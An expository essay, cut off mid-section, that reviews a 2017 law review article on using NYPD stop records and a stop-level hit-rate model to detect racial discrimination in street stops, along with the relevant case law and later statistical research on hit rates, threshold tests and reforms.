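# "Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data" (Goel, Perelman, Shroff and Sklansky, 2017)

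## What problem did the article set out to solve?

*Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data*, published in the New Criminal Law Review in spring 2017, is about racial bias in street stops by American police. Data scientists Sharad Goel of Stanford and Ravi Shroff of New York University wrote it with David Alan Sklansky, a Stanford law professor, and Maya Perelman, a recent Stanford Law School graduate. Other legal scholars were then writing about the powers that large datasets would give the police. Goel and colleagues instead examined how judges, researchers and police chiefs could use the same data to oversee the police. They compare big data to body cameras, which threaten privacy but also create a record that can be used to check an officer's conduct.

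"Combatting Police Discrimination in the Age of Big Data" addresses a problem in constitutional law, which forbids racially discriminatory stops but makes them very hard to prove. Goel et al. use New York as their example, where police rules require officers to fill in a form after each stop. They use those forms to estimate the chance that any particular stop would turn up a weapon, which they call the stop-level hit rate.

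### Stops, frisks and reasonable suspicion

A Terry stop is a brief police detention of someone whom an officer suspects of a crime. It is named after *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in which the US Supreme Court settled whether the Fourth Amendment's ban on "unreasonable searches and seizures" covered detentions short of an arrest. The Court ruled that it did, but let officers make these stops on reasonable suspicion, which takes less evidence than the probable cause needed for an arrest. Reasonable suspicion means the officer can state specific facts that point to crime. A hunch is not enough, as the Congressional Research Service's *Racial Profiling* notes.

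After stopping someone, an officer may frisk them, which means patting down their outer clothing for weapons, only if the officer separately suspects that the person is armed and dangerous. An officer can therefore have grounds to stop someone but not to frisk them. People commonly refer to the two together as "stop-and-frisk", and lawyers also often say "Terry stop" when they mean both.

Stop-and-frisk was already notorious when the Supreme Court approved it. Three months earlier, a national commission had named it as a leading contributor to the urban riots of 1967, and the justices acknowledged complaints that police used it to harass black people. Requiring officers to state their reasons for a stop was supposed to curb this harassment, since an officer who has to explain a stop has less room to act on race alone.

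### Why the Fourth Amendment catches so little

In practice, courts accept almost any reason for a stop. Judges weigh all the circumstances together, and the Supreme Court has accepted factors such as the character of the area, a person's dress or haircut, evasive behavior, and resemblance to a government profile of drug couriers. Dissenting in a 1989 case about that profile, Justice Thurgood Marshall listed signs that officers had cited in earlier cases, including getting off the plane first and getting off last, buying a one-way ticket and buying a round-trip ticket, and acting nervously and acting too calmly. Judges also defer to police experience, on the theory that trained officers notice things other people miss. Goel and colleagues conclude that an officer with even a little imagination can nearly always find an acceptable reason, and that challenges rarely succeed unless the officer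 admits to having had no reason.

In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that an officer's motive for a stop is irrelevant under the Fourth Amendment if the objective facts justify the stop. An officer had pulled over two black motorists who waited at a stop sign for more than twenty seconds and then turned without signaling. The motorists objected that the traffic violation might have been a pretext. The Court rejected that objection and said people should bring complaints about racially selective enforcement under the Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment.

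### The demand for intent

Equal protection claims face their own obstacle. Under *Washington v. Davis* (1976), claimants must show both disparate impact, meaning a heavier burden on one racial group whatever the motive, and discriminatory intent, meaning that officials acted at least partly because of that effect. Acting with knowledge of the effect is not enough. Goel and colleagues treat intent as roughly the same as animus, which slightly overstates the requirement. As Judge Shira Scheindlin explained in *Floyd v. City of New York* (2013), plaintiffs need only show that race was one motivating factor, not that officials bore ill will. Still, few officers will say that race motivated them at all. *Race and Adjudication*, a chapter in a volume on criminal justice reform, likewise concludes that defendants without "smoking gun" evidence of racist intent effectively have no claim.

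Even getting access to the government's files is hard. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), the Supreme Court required defendants seeking access to show first that the authorities had spared people of another race in the same situation. This is nearly impossible for street stops because the police keep no records of the people they don't stop. Some lower courts have accepted statistics instead.

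*McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a death penalty case from Georgia, made it hard to prove discriminatory intent with statistics. The defendant's lawyers presented a study in which people charged with killing white victims were 4.3 times as likely to be sentenced to death as people charged with killing black victims. The Court conceded that the figures suggested a disparity correlated with race, but upheld the sentence because the defendant had not shown that the prosecutor, judge or jurors in his own case acted with a discriminatory purpose. Statistics alone could prove intent only if the pattern was "stark". The standard example is *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), in which San Francisco officials refused laundry permits to every Chinese applicant and granted them to all but one of the others.

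Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to policing. In *Anderson v. Cornejo* (2004), black women whom customs inspectors had searched at Chicago's O'Hare airport relied on hit rates. A hit rate is the share of stops, frisks or searches that find what the police were looking for. A lower rate for one group suggests that officers search its members on weaker evidence. Strip searches found contraband on 27.6% of the black women searched and 61.6% of the black men. Judge Frank Easterbrook replied that this was evidence of disparate impact, not of different treatment. He also faulted the data, which were national estimates from the wrong year, but he did not reject the use of hit rates.

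### Compared with whom?

A large part of the difficulty in detecting discrimination is finding a benchmark, meaning the racial make-up that police stops would have without discrimination. If half of the people police stop are black, that figure means little without a benchmark to compare it with. The racial make-up of residents is an easy benchmark but often a poor one, because residents are not all equally likely to be on the street or to be speeding.

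The New Jersey Superior Court case *State v. Soto* (1996) shows how much work a convincing benchmark takes. Seventeen black defendants argued that state troopers had singled them out on the New Jersey Turnpike. Researchers drove the road with calibrated speedometers and counted the cars that overtook them, so that they could compare the drivers troopers stopped with the drivers who were speeding. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *ACLU Says NJ Officials Still in Denial on Racial Profiling*, black people made up 13.5% of drivers and 15% of speeders on that stretch, but 46.2% of those the police stopped. The judge found a prima facie case, meaning enough evidence to require a response from the state, and the state later dropped its appeal. But former troopers also testified that the force had trained and coached them to make race-based stops, so *Soto* is a weaker precedent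 for purely statistical proof than it may appear from the percentages.

The Justice Department tried a similar method in North Carolina and lost. In 2012 it sued Terry Johnson, the sheriff of Alamance County, over the treatment of Latino residents. Its researchers watched traffic on selected roads and noted each driver's apparent ethnicity and any traffic violation. Mike Meno, of the ACLU of North Carolina, reported the resulting testimony that deputies on three highways were about 4, 9 and 10 times as likely to stop Latino drivers as similarly situated non-Latino drivers. The hit rates also suggested discrimination, since deputies found drugs in about 6% of their searches of Hispanic drivers and in 30% of their searches of other drivers.

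In *United States of America v. Johnson* (2015), Judge Thomas Schroeder dismissed the case. He objected that the surveyor had decided who was Hispanic by eye, without any standard. This complaint is odd in one respect, because a deputy who discriminates also goes by how a driver looks. He also objected that the analysis of hit rates did not separate searches by consent from other kinds. This objection has more force, because a difference in the mix could account for some of the gap in hit rates. But better data might not have changed the outcome, since he also held that statistics cannot be the sole proof of a constitutional violation in such cases. The government appealed and then settled, and the appeals court dismissed the case by agreement in August 2016 without ruling on the statistics, according to the case summary by Postel, He and colleagues, *United States v. Johnson*.

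Goel and colleagues find some encouragement in how judges have rejected such evidence. Several criticized the particular numbers, which implies that they might have accepted stronger ones. The plainest statement came from Judge Julie Robinson (2003), in *United States v. Mesa-Roche*. The defendant had shown that Hispanics made up a much larger share of one Kansas officer's stops than of his colleagues'. (The article calls the officer a state trooper, but the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas' *United States v. Duque-Nava* (2004), which reused the evidence, indicates that he was a deputy in the Russell County sheriff's office.) Robinson called the showing strong but ruled against the defendant because he had little direct evidence about his own stop. She then described a study that would be "well on the road" to identifying a racial motive. Researchers would observe how officers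 assess people, record the factors behind every stop, and determine which race-neutral factors were sound and effective. They could then evaluate an individual officer's decisions using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from several known facts.

In 2003 hardly any police department had the records for this. New York was the exception, but its records contain the officer's own account, written after the event, which is not quite what Robinson had in mind.

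### *Floyd v. City of New York*

The New York form is the UF-250. The version at issue in *Floyd*, a class action by black and Hispanic New Yorkers, consisted largely of checkboxes, including "furtive movements", "suspicious bulge" and one for an area with a high incidence of the suspected crime. The police department had used some version of the form since 1964 but did not release the electronic database until a state judge ordered it to in 2008. The database became the main evidence in *Floyd* about 4.4 million stops between January 2004 and June 2012.

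Some of the figures were not in dispute. Officers frisked 52% of the people they stopped and found a weapon in 1.5% of those frisks. In 88% of stops they neither arrested the person nor issued a summons. Black people accounted for 52% of stops and about 23% of the city's residents; white people accounted for 10% of stops and 33% of residents. From 2004 to 2009, excluding stops that followed a radio call, officers gave "furtive movements" as a reason on 42% of forms, yet stops were 18% more likely to end in an arrest when that box was unchecked. One officer testified that a furtive movement could include changing direction, looking back and forth, or stuttering. Stops were also 22% more likely to lead to an arrest when the high-crime box was unchecked, and officers checked it about 55% of the time whatever the level of crime in the neighborhood.

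The experts disagreed about which benchmark to use. The city's experts compared the people police stopped with victims' descriptions of criminals and found a close match. Black and Hispanic people made up 87% of stops in 2011 and 2012 and about 83% of known suspects. Scheindlin rejected the comparison. Nearly nine in ten stops led to no further action, and only 13% were based on a match with a specific description, so she saw no reason to expect the people in those stops to resemble criminals. She preferred the benchmark of Jeffrey Fagan, the plaintiffs' expert, which combined local population with local crime rates. By that measure, police stopped black and Hispanic people more often than white people within the same neighborhoods, including those with little crime.

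This established disparate impact. To assess intent, Scheindlin considered statements by police commanders. An officer had secretly recorded a deputy inspector telling him to stop "the right people" and specifying black males aged 14 to about 21. The department's highest-ranking uniformed officer agreed in court that "the right people" were, at times, young black and Hispanic men. A state senator testified that the police commissioner had said he wanted to instill fear in such young men, and the commissioner did not appear at trial to deny it.

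Goel and colleagues read the ruling to mean that Scheindlin could not have found an equal protection violation without evidence of this kind, which plaintiffs almost never have. Her opinion is somewhat less restrictive than that. She wrote that courts may infer intent from circumstantial evidence, and her second theory, that senior officials had been deliberately indifferent to discrimination by their subordinates, did not require direct evidence of the officials' own motives. But she never inferred intent from statistics alone, so Goel and colleagues are right that *Floyd* left the *McCleskey* problem unsolved.

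In her ruling, Scheindlin ordered policy changes and an independent monitor. The city's next administration moved to settle over the police unions' objections, and the appeals court sent the case back to allow a settlement, as the ABA Journal reported. The remedial process is still producing research, including CUNY ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), which assesses how often officers fail to report stops, how often stops violate the Fourth Amendment, and whether stops comply with the Fourteenth.

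Scheindlin decided much less about individual stops. The trial covered nineteen stops of twelve people. She held both the stop and the frisk unlawful in nine cases, held only the frisk unlawful in five, and ruled the other five unproven. For the millions of other stops, she had only Fagan's sorting of the forms. He had treated some boxes, such as "casing" a victim or location, as sufficient grounds alone, and others, such as "furtive movements", as sufficient only in combination. By this method, at least 200,000 stops lacked reasonable suspicion. Scheindlin thought the real number was far higher, since Fagan had not counted stops where the officer checked only "furtive movements" and the high-crime box. Yet she did not declare all such stops unlawful, and she wrote that the full extent of the violations "will almost certainly never be known". A New Yorker stopped for those two reasons could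 cite her finding that both were weak signs of crime in general, but would still have to show that the officer lacked grounds in that particular case. Goel and colleagues designed the stop-level hit rate to help show this.

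## How is a stop's chance of finding a weapon calculated, and can the numbers be trusted?

The stop-level hit rate (SHR) comes from *Precinct or Prejudice?* (2016), an earlier statistical paper in which Goel, Rao and Shroff tried to settle a disagreement about New York's street stops. Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss had found in 2007 that police stopped minorities more often than white people, even relative to each group's local crime rate. But Decio Coviello and Nicola Persico had found no evidence of racial bias in 2013.

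The 2016 paper focuses on weapon stops, in which the officer recorded a suspicion of criminal possession of a weapon. These were about a quarter of all stops, and their success is easy to measure because the officer either finds a weapon or doesn't. Arrests are harder to interpret. If police arrest a larger share of the white people they stop than of the black people they stop, it could mean that they stop black people on weaker evidence or that they arrest white people too readily.

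### From a form to a probability

From each UF-250, the researchers took what the officer would have known before the stop:

- the person's race, sex, age, height, weight and build
- the precinct, and whether the stop took place indoors, in public housing or on public transit
- the date and time
- the reasons for suspicion that the officer checked
- whether the stop followed a radio call, whether the officer was in uniform, and how long the officer had watched the person

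They added the local hit rate, which is the share of the previous year's weapon stops that found a weapon, with nearby stops counting for more. A stop d kilometers away gets a weight of e^(−d²/2), so a stop at the same spot counts in full, one a kilometer away counts 61% as much, and one three kilometers away counts about 1% as much.

Logistic regression then turns these facts into a probability:

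P(weapon) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = Σₖ αₖxₖ + Σₖ≤ₗ βₖₗxₖxₗ

Each x is one fact about the stop. It may be a number, such as the person's age, or 1 if the officer checked a box and 0 if not. The weight α is how much a fact raises or lowers z by itself, and β is the extra effect of two facts together. A higher z means a higher probability of finding a weapon. A z of −4.6 corresponds to a 1% chance, and −2.9 to about 5%. The pairs allow a fact's effect to depend on the setting. For example, "suspicious clothing" lowered the estimate sharply in one Brooklyn precinct. Including all the pairs, the model has 7,705 features.

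A computer found the weights by going through the stops one at a time and adjusting the weights slightly after each. The researchers ended the process after one pass, which helps keep a model from fitting chance patterns in the data, and averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the stops.

The two publications differ on which stops they used. In the law review article, Goel and colleagues wrote that they had fitted the model to 472,344 weapon stops from 2008 through 2010. The more detailed account in the 2016 paper gives 301,513 stops with complete forms from 2009 and 2010, with the 2008 stops supplying only local hit rates. The larger figure seems to be the count of all weapon stops in those three years. In both accounts, the researchers then applied the model to 288,158 weapon stops from 2011 and 2012. (Adding 472,344 and 288,158 gives the roughly 760,000 stops that the article's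 introduction misdates to 2008–2010.)

### Checking the predictions

The researchers tested the model on the 2011 and 2012 stops, which they had not used to fit it. They drew random pairs in which one stop had found a weapon and the other had not. The model gave the higher probability to the stop with the weapon 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

A model can rank stops well and still get the probabilities wrong, so the researchers also checked its calibration, or whether stops with a predicted 5% chance of finding a weapon do so 5% of the time. The model gave 7,310 stops a 5% chance, and officers found weapons in 367 of them, or 5.0%. Predictions also matched the hit rates within individual precincts and racial groups. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, ranked stops equally well. Officers can only guess a stranger's age, height and weight, but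 realistic errors in those guesses changed the estimates by only 0.1 percentage points on average.

### What the estimates showed

In 2011 and 2012, 3% of weapon stops found a weapon. The weapon was usually a knife; from 2008 to 2012, only 12% of the weapon stops that found a weapon found a gun. In 43% of the 2011–2012 stops, the estimated chance of finding any weapon was below 1%, and in 19% it was below 0.5%. The figures varied greatly by race.

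| Person stopped | Stops with under a 1% chance of a weapon | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 49% | 2.5% |
| Hispanic | 34% | 3.6% |
| White | 19% | 11% |

Much of the racial gap in hit rates comes from where police make stops. The researchers divided each precinct into public housing, public transit and everywhere else. Hit rates ranged from under 1% in Brownsville's public housing to over 30% on transit in Midtown Manhattan. Across the city, the hit rate for white people was about 4.5 times the rate for black people. Within the same area, it was only about twice as high on average, though it was still higher in nearly every area.

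Because race is one of the predictors, the researchers also recalculated each stop of a black person as if the person were white, with everything else unchanged. This raised the average estimated chance of finding a weapon from 2.5% to 3.8%. For the 42,941 black people whom police stopped in public housing, the hit rate was 1%. Changing only their race raised the estimate to 1.3%, while moving the same people to the street raised it to 2%. Goel and colleagues therefore described local differences in policing as a primary cause of the racial disparity, with discrimination adding to it. The law review article emphasizes discrimination more. Neither publication can determine whether officers were prejudiced or wrongly believed that black people were more likely to carry weapons.

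These comparisons don't need a benchmark, which the experts in *Floyd* could not agree on, because the researchers look only at people the police stopped and ask how often the suspicion was correct. But the researchers must rely on the officers' own records.

### How far can the forms be trusted?

Officers fill in the UF-250 form after the stop, so one who found a knife might check "suspicious bulge", while one who found nothing might check "furtive movements". The model would then seem to predict weapons from reasons that officers chose after they knew the result.

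Goel and colleagues saw no sign that officers were commonly filling in forms to match the outcome of a stop. Most weapon stops found no weapon, and stops for other suspected crimes often did, so officers were not choosing the suspected crime to fit what they found. They could still have adjusted their reasons for suspicion. Goel and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but saw no obvious motive for it. Calibration cannot settle the question, because officers filled in the forms the same way in both periods. If they did adjust their reasons to match the outcome, the model would underestimate the chance of finding a weapon in stops that found none, and the 43% figure would be too high.

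The form may also omit things the officer saw. The argument in the article on this point is mainly legal. Officers must be able to state their reasons, and the police department designs the form, so if some furtive movements are more suspicious than others, the department can have officers record the difference. This is a fair answer to a department defending its stops, but it does not make the estimates more accurate.

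In 2016 Goel and colleagues acknowledged that missing information might lead them to overstate the number of low-chance stops. It could also lead them to understate that number. With no information, the model would give every stop the average chance of 3%, so none would be below 1%, while with perfect information it would give 97% of stops a chance of zero. Missing information also makes the estimate for any one stop less certain.

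### People the police did not stop

The records cover only people whom police stopped. If two people on the same corner both have a bulging pocket and an officer stops only one, the officer may have noticed something else about that person. Goel and colleagues therefore warn against using the model to estimate the chance that a random person on the street has a weapon. They add that the model may need refitting if officers change how they make stops.

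Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, examined what could happen if police ignored such a warning and used a similar model, fitted to New York's weapon stops, to choose whom to stop across the whole city. They adjusted the model so that, among people in the stop records, it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group. Then they reweighted the records to match the city's population by race and precinct. The model would still target 11% of innocent white people, but 14% to 20% of innocent people in the other groups.

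These percentages are rough because the reweighting assumes that New Yorkers in general give police the same grounds for suspicion as stopped people of the same race and precinct. Kallus and Zhou also note that the 2016 paper instead proposed a second check on people an officer already wanted to stop.

In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2020) found that biased records can have the opposite effect. Suppose police search white people only when they look very suspicious, but search black people on weak grounds. The white people in the records will then be unusually risky in ways the data do not capture, so a model will overestimate risk more for white people in general than for black people. Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York data by deleting some searches to simulate different degrees of police bias. The more biased the simulated police were against black people, the fewer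 black people the model placed in the riskier half. This applies to models that predict what a search will find, as the SHR model does for stops, but a model that predicts whom police will search copies their bias.

In 2020, political scientists Dean Knox, Will Lowe and Jonathan Mummolo began a wider debate about research that relies on stop records. If police stop black people on weaker grounds, the black people in the records will on average have done less to attract suspicion than the white people. Equal treatment after the stop, such as equal use of force, could then hide discrimination. This is mainly a problem for studies of what officers do after a stop. The SHR concerns the decision to stop, and stopping black people on weaker grounds would tend to lower their hit rate.

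### Same standard, different hit rates

Hit rates can mislead even when the records are perfect. Suppose police stop everyone who has more than a 5% chance of carrying a weapon, whatever their race. Group A has 100 people with a 6% chance and 100 with a 20% chance. Police can expect to find 6 + 20 = 26 weapons in 200 stops, a hit rate of 13%. Group B has 100 people with a 6% chance but only 20 with a 20% chance, so police can expect 6 + 4 = 10 weapons in 120 stops, or 8.3%. The lower rate looks like discrimination against group B, although police applied the same rule to everyone.

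A hit rate is an average over everyone police stop, but discrimination, in the sense of a double standard, concerns the least suspicious people they are willing to stop. This is called the problem of infra-marginality.

The law review article does not discuss this problem, although its racial comparisons are vulnerable to it. Estimating a separate chance for each stop does not help. In the example, 50% of stops in group A and 83% in group B have less than a 10% chance of finding a weapon, so a gap like the one between 49% and 19% could arise even if police held both groups to the same standard. Comparing black people with similarly situated white people does not fully solve the problem either. If the chances are 2.5% and 3.8%, police who stopped everyone above 1% would stop both groups. An innocent explanation would have to hold in nearly every part of the city, which makes it less plausible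 but not impossible. The problem does not affect the finding that 43% of weapon stops had less than a 1% chance of success, because that finding does not compare groups.

### Tests that followed

Threshold tests try to estimate the standard officers apply when deciding whether to stop or search someone. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) presents a faster version of a test that Camelia Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel introduced in 2017. Both versions assume that each person has some probability of carrying a weapon, and that officers act when that probability exceeds a threshold, which may depend on race and precinct. The share of people above the threshold gives the rate of stops or searches, and the average probability among those people gives the hit rate. A computer looks for the thresholds and the spread of risk in each group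 that best fit both rates. A lower threshold for one group suggests discrimination against it.

Yuan and Ye (2026), in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, reran this test on 723,553 New York stops and again found that police favored white people. They then compared stops in daylight and darkness, because officers can't see a person's race as easily at night. For this comparison, they used 146,491 stops from hours that are light in some seasons and dark in others, and required each group's risk to stay the same and its threshold to be no higher after dark. They reached the same overall conclusion but reported additional disparities.

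The comparison with darkness adds little support. Lower thresholds at night are not necessarily closer together, as Yuan and Ye argue they will be. For example, two thresholds of 5% could fall to 4% and 1%. Yuan and Ye also found large drops in bias at night in some brightly lit precincts, where darkness should matter least, and little or no drop in poorly lit ones. They suggest that police practices differ between day and night, which would make it hard to isolate the effect of visibility.

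Jongbin Jung and colleagues developed another method, risk-adjusted regression. Ordinary regressions compare people who match on many recorded facts. Some of those facts have little to do with risk, and adjusting for them can hide a disparity. Jung and colleagues instead estimate each person's risk, then compare how police treat people of different races with the same risk. In New York's records, they found larger racial disparities than traditional methods had shown. Gaebler and Goel, in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), consider the method effective but note that it requires detailed records on each person. They also criticize threshold tests because the results depend on an assumed shape for the risk distribution, and the data alone cannot determine that shape.

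Their own robust outcome test needs only each group's search rate and hit rate. It indicates discrimination in searches if police search one group more often and also find contraband on its members less often. Suppose each group in the example above has 1,000 people, and police stop 20% of group A and 12% of group B. Group B has the lower hit rate, but police also stop its members less often, so the test is correctly inconclusive.

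Gaebler and Goel prove that when the two figures agree, the conclusion is correct under one main condition. One group's share of the people at each level of risk must consistently rise or consistently fall as risk increases. They found that this condition roughly held in data on lending, law students, criminal defendants and police stops. It can fail if risk is much easier to judge in one group than in another.

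They applied the test to searches in 2.8 million stops by 56 California police agencies in 2022. It indicated discrimination against black people in 33 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32, and nearly all the other results were inconclusive. Hit rates alone would have suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people compared with black people.

Gaebler and Goel list the 2017 article among earlier findings that their result strengthens. Applying the test to New York's stops requires a benchmark, but a crude one is enough. Black people made up 61% of weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 and about 23% of residents, while white people made up 4% of stops and 33% of residents. There were therefore roughly 22 times as many weapon stops per black resident as per white resident. The benchmark would have to be wrong by a factor of more than twenty to reverse the comparison.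 Since the hit rate for black people was also much lower, both parts of the test point to discrimination against them.

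## What does the article ask of police departments, and would it work?

Goel and colleagues suggest two ways for a police department to act on its own stop records. Officers could apply a simple points rule, the Terry score, before deciding to stop someone. Or managers could tell officers to cut back on the kinds of stops that rarely find a weapon and fall mostly on minorities. Goel and colleagues expect either change to make stops fairer and more effective. Later research mostly supports the prediction about effectiveness, but the evidence on fairness is weaker.

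### The Terry score

An officer on the street could not work out the full SHR model without a hand-held computer. The Terry score uses only three of the boxes on the UF-250 form:

- suspicious bulge: 1 point
- sights and sounds of criminal activity: 1 point
- suspicious object: 3 points

The department would choose a threshold of one to five points for each area, and officers would generally stop only people who reached it.

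Suppose an officer hears breaking glass and sees a man hurrying away with a bulge under his jacket. The man scores one point for the noise and one for the bulge, so the officer should stop him where the threshold is one or two, but not where it is three. A man who turns around when he sees a patrol car, late at night in a neighborhood with many robberies, scores 0, so under the rule the officer should leave him alone in every part of the city. In 2011, an officer could have stopped him and checked the boxes for "furtive movements" and a high-crime area.

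Goel and colleagues estimate that this rule would have let New York officers find half the weapons they found with only 8% of the stops, or 90% of the weapons with 66% of the stops. Since 3% of weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 found a weapon, the estimates imply these hit rates:

| Stops made | Weapons found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 3% |
| 66% | 90% | about 4% |
| 8% | 50% | about 19% |

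A department that wants to keep finding nearly all weapons can therefore cut far fewer stops than one willing to miss half of them. Goel and colleagues also write that police could drastically reduce weapon stops without finding significantly fewer guns. But the estimates cover all weapons, most of which were knives.

The estimates also assume that officers would keep filling in the form as they did when nothing depended on the score. Under the rule, an officer who wanted to stop someone would only have to report a bulge. This risk is real, as one stop in *Floyd* shows. The computerized form for the stop of 13-year-old Devin Almonor listed a suspicious bulge, but the officer had not checked that box on the form he filled in right after the stop, and he later testified that he had not seen a bulge.

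Goel and colleagues suggest that researchers, police chiefs and elected officials consider using statistics to guide some kinds of stops, perhaps only as a presumption that officers could depart from. They call the idea speculative, and do not want New York to adopt it "tomorrow" or departments across the country to start devising formulas. They answer the objection that a street stop depends too much on context for statistics to guide it by arguing that police in big cities make most stops as part of organized programs, which departments can change.

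### Random stops

In 2011, the legal scholars Bernard Harcourt and Tracey Meares proposed randomizing Terry stops, so that officers' prejudices could not influence whom they stop. Goel and colleagues answer that using the SHR could protect people from discrimination just as well, while still requiring suspicion of each person stopped and finding more weapons.

The article is probably right about the weapons, since the three facts in the Terry score help predict which stops will turn up a weapon. Random stops also face a legal obstacle. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the Supreme Court struck down random stops of drivers to check their licenses, and in *City of Indianapolis v. Edmond* (2000) it rejected highway checkpoints aimed at finding drugs.

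But a score protects people less well than random selection, which would prevent officers from singling people out by race. A score applies only after an officer has noticed someone, so an officer who looks for bulges mainly under black men's jackets could still follow the rule perfectly.

### Cutting back categories of stops

If a points rule proved impractical, managers could use the SHR to find categories of stops that rarely yield weapons and disproportionately affect minorities. Goel and colleagues imagine a manager telling officers that stops for furtive movements, particularly in Brownsville, yield few weapons and mostly involve black or Hispanic people, and that they should make fewer of these stops. By the time the article appeared, the police department had removed "furtive movements" from its form.

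The closest thing to a test of this approach was in New York. Officers already had to note the details of each stop in their activity logs. On March 5, 2013, shortly before the *Floyd* trial, the department ordered them to give their supervisors a copy of these notes, including their reasons for the stop, after every shift. Mummolo, in *Modern Police Tactics, Police-Citizen Interactions, and the Prospects for Reform* (2018), compared weapon stops just before and just after the order. The hit rate had been about 3.5% for years, and it immediately rose by 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the statistical model. Officers made far fewer weapon stops, but at first they found about as many weapons as before.

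This is good causal evidence, because anything else that affects hit rates is unlikely to have changed on the same day. Mummolo also checked whether officers had relabeled unsuccessful weapon stops as stops for other crimes. Stops for other crimes did not increase, and the share of them that found weapons hardly changed, so relabeling is an unlikely explanation.

Some of the six officers Mummolo interviewed said the order made them expect more scrutiny, and that they or their colleagues no longer made doubtful stops. Scrutiny seems to have affected the hit rate more than the number of stops did, since stops had already fallen sharply in 2012 without much change in the rate.

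The order differed slightly from what Goel and colleagues propose because it named no category of stop. But it suggests that many officers already knew which of their stops were weak and needed only a reason to avoid them.

### Can police find weapons with fewer stops?

Chohlas-Wood, Gerchick, Goel, Shroff and colleagues repeated the New York calculation with a broader set of stops in *Identifying and Measuring Excessive and Discriminatory Policing* (2022). They fitted a model to 622,826 stops from 2009 and 2010 in which officers frisked someone, whatever the suspected crime, and applied it to stops from the next two years. They estimated that officers could have found nearly 90% of the weapons by making only the half of these stops most likely to turn one up. This is better than the Terry score, which would have found 90% of weapons with 66% of weapon stops, but it requires the full model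 and concerns a different set of stops. The estimate also comes from past records, so it doesn't show what officers would do if the department changed the rules.

In *Do Cops Know Who to Stop?* (2023), Abrams, Fang and Goonetilleke used the sudden fall in police stops in 2020 as a natural experiment. Hit rates generally rose as stops and frisks fell. They ruled out several other explanations, including changes in crime and in the number of people on the street. Like Mummolo's results, this suggests that when police have a reason to make fewer stops, they tend to drop the weaker ones.

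In *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025) then compared 16 large cities, using more than 8 million pedestrian and vehicle stops from 2019 to 2023. Frisks fell substantially, and the share that found a gun rose in almost every city. The share that found contraband of any kind, mostly drugs, changed little. Abrams and Goonetilleke think this is because police are allowed to frisk people only for weapons, so finding drugs is largely a matter of chance. They stress that none of their results are causal. For example, gun ownership rose during the pandemic, which could have raised the share of frisks that found a gun even if officers had not become more selective.

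Evidence from Texas is less encouraging about officers' judgment. Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, studied searches by highway troopers after they stopped drivers for speeding. Which trooper stops a driver at a given place and time is largely a matter of chance, so the researchers could compare troopers who search often with those who rarely do. If troopers searched the most suspicious drivers first, those who searched more often would find contraband in a smaller share of their searches. Instead, the share was about the same for troopers who searched twice as often. Troopers apparently could not tell which of the drivers they might search were more likely to be carrying contraband.

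That may not be true of street stops, because an officer on foot can watch someone for several minutes, while a highway trooper may have only a brief look at a driver. If it were true, simply telling officers to make half as many stops would halve the number of weapons they find. A statistical rule could help most where officers judge badly, provided their records contain useful clues. New York's stop forms do, since the SHR model can predict fairly well which stops will turn up a weapon.

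### Would stops also become fairer?

Goel and colleagues expect fairness to improve because the weakest stops fall most heavily on black people. If police had made none of the weapon stops in 2011 and 2012 with less than a 1% estimated chance of success, they would have made 43% fewer weapon stops and found at most about 14% fewer weapons. Stops of black people would have fallen by 49% and stops of white people by 19%. The black share of weapon stops would have fallen from 61% to about 55%, and the white share would have risen from 4% to about 6%. Police would still have stopped nearly ten black people for every white person, down from about fifteen.

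Black New Yorkers would have experienced about half as many weapon stops, and officers would have found nothing in most of the stops avoided. A department could therefore greatly reduce the burden on black residents while leaving much of the racial disparity in place.

The disparity need not shrink at all, because officers who become more selective do not necessarily start applying the same standard to everyone. The 2013 order spared many people a pointless stop, but Mummolo found no evidence that it closed the racial gaps in hit rates. He found some evidence that hit rates improved more for white people and in neighborhoods with more white residents, though the estimates were imprecise. Abrams and colleagues found mixed evidence on racial disparities when stops fell in 2020.

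A department could instead address the disparity directly. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used risk-adjusted regression and found that New York officers frisked black and Hispanic people considerably more often than white people with the same estimated risk of carrying a weapon. Applying the same risk threshold to everyone would remove that difference if the risk estimates were accurate.

Feigenberg and Miller conclude that Texas troopers could find more contraband by searching every group at the same rate, without changing the total number of searches. At the same place and time, troopers were about 160% more likely to search black drivers than white drivers, and about 70% more likely to search Hispanic drivers. Yet searches of black drivers were about 15% less likely to find contraband than searches of white drivers, and searches of Hispanic drivers were about 30% less likely. Feigenberg and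 Miller's comparison of troopers is causal, but their conclusion about equal search rates is a projection. They warn that troopers might respond in unexpected ways if ordered to equalize search rates.

The result may also depend on what police look for. In Washington, D.C., Abrams and Goonetilleke found that frisks of black and white pedestrians turned up contraband at similar rates, 19% and 17%. But 10% of frisks of black pedestrians found a gun, compared with 5% for white pedestrians. The pattern was similar in New York, Los Angeles and Oakland. A score designed to find guns might therefore reduce racial disparities less than one that also counts knives, and could even increase them.

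### Do stops deter crime?

Police might object that the main purpose of these stops is to deter people from carrying weapons, not to find them. If people expect to be searched, they may leave their weapons at home, so a low rate of finding weapons could be a sign of success.

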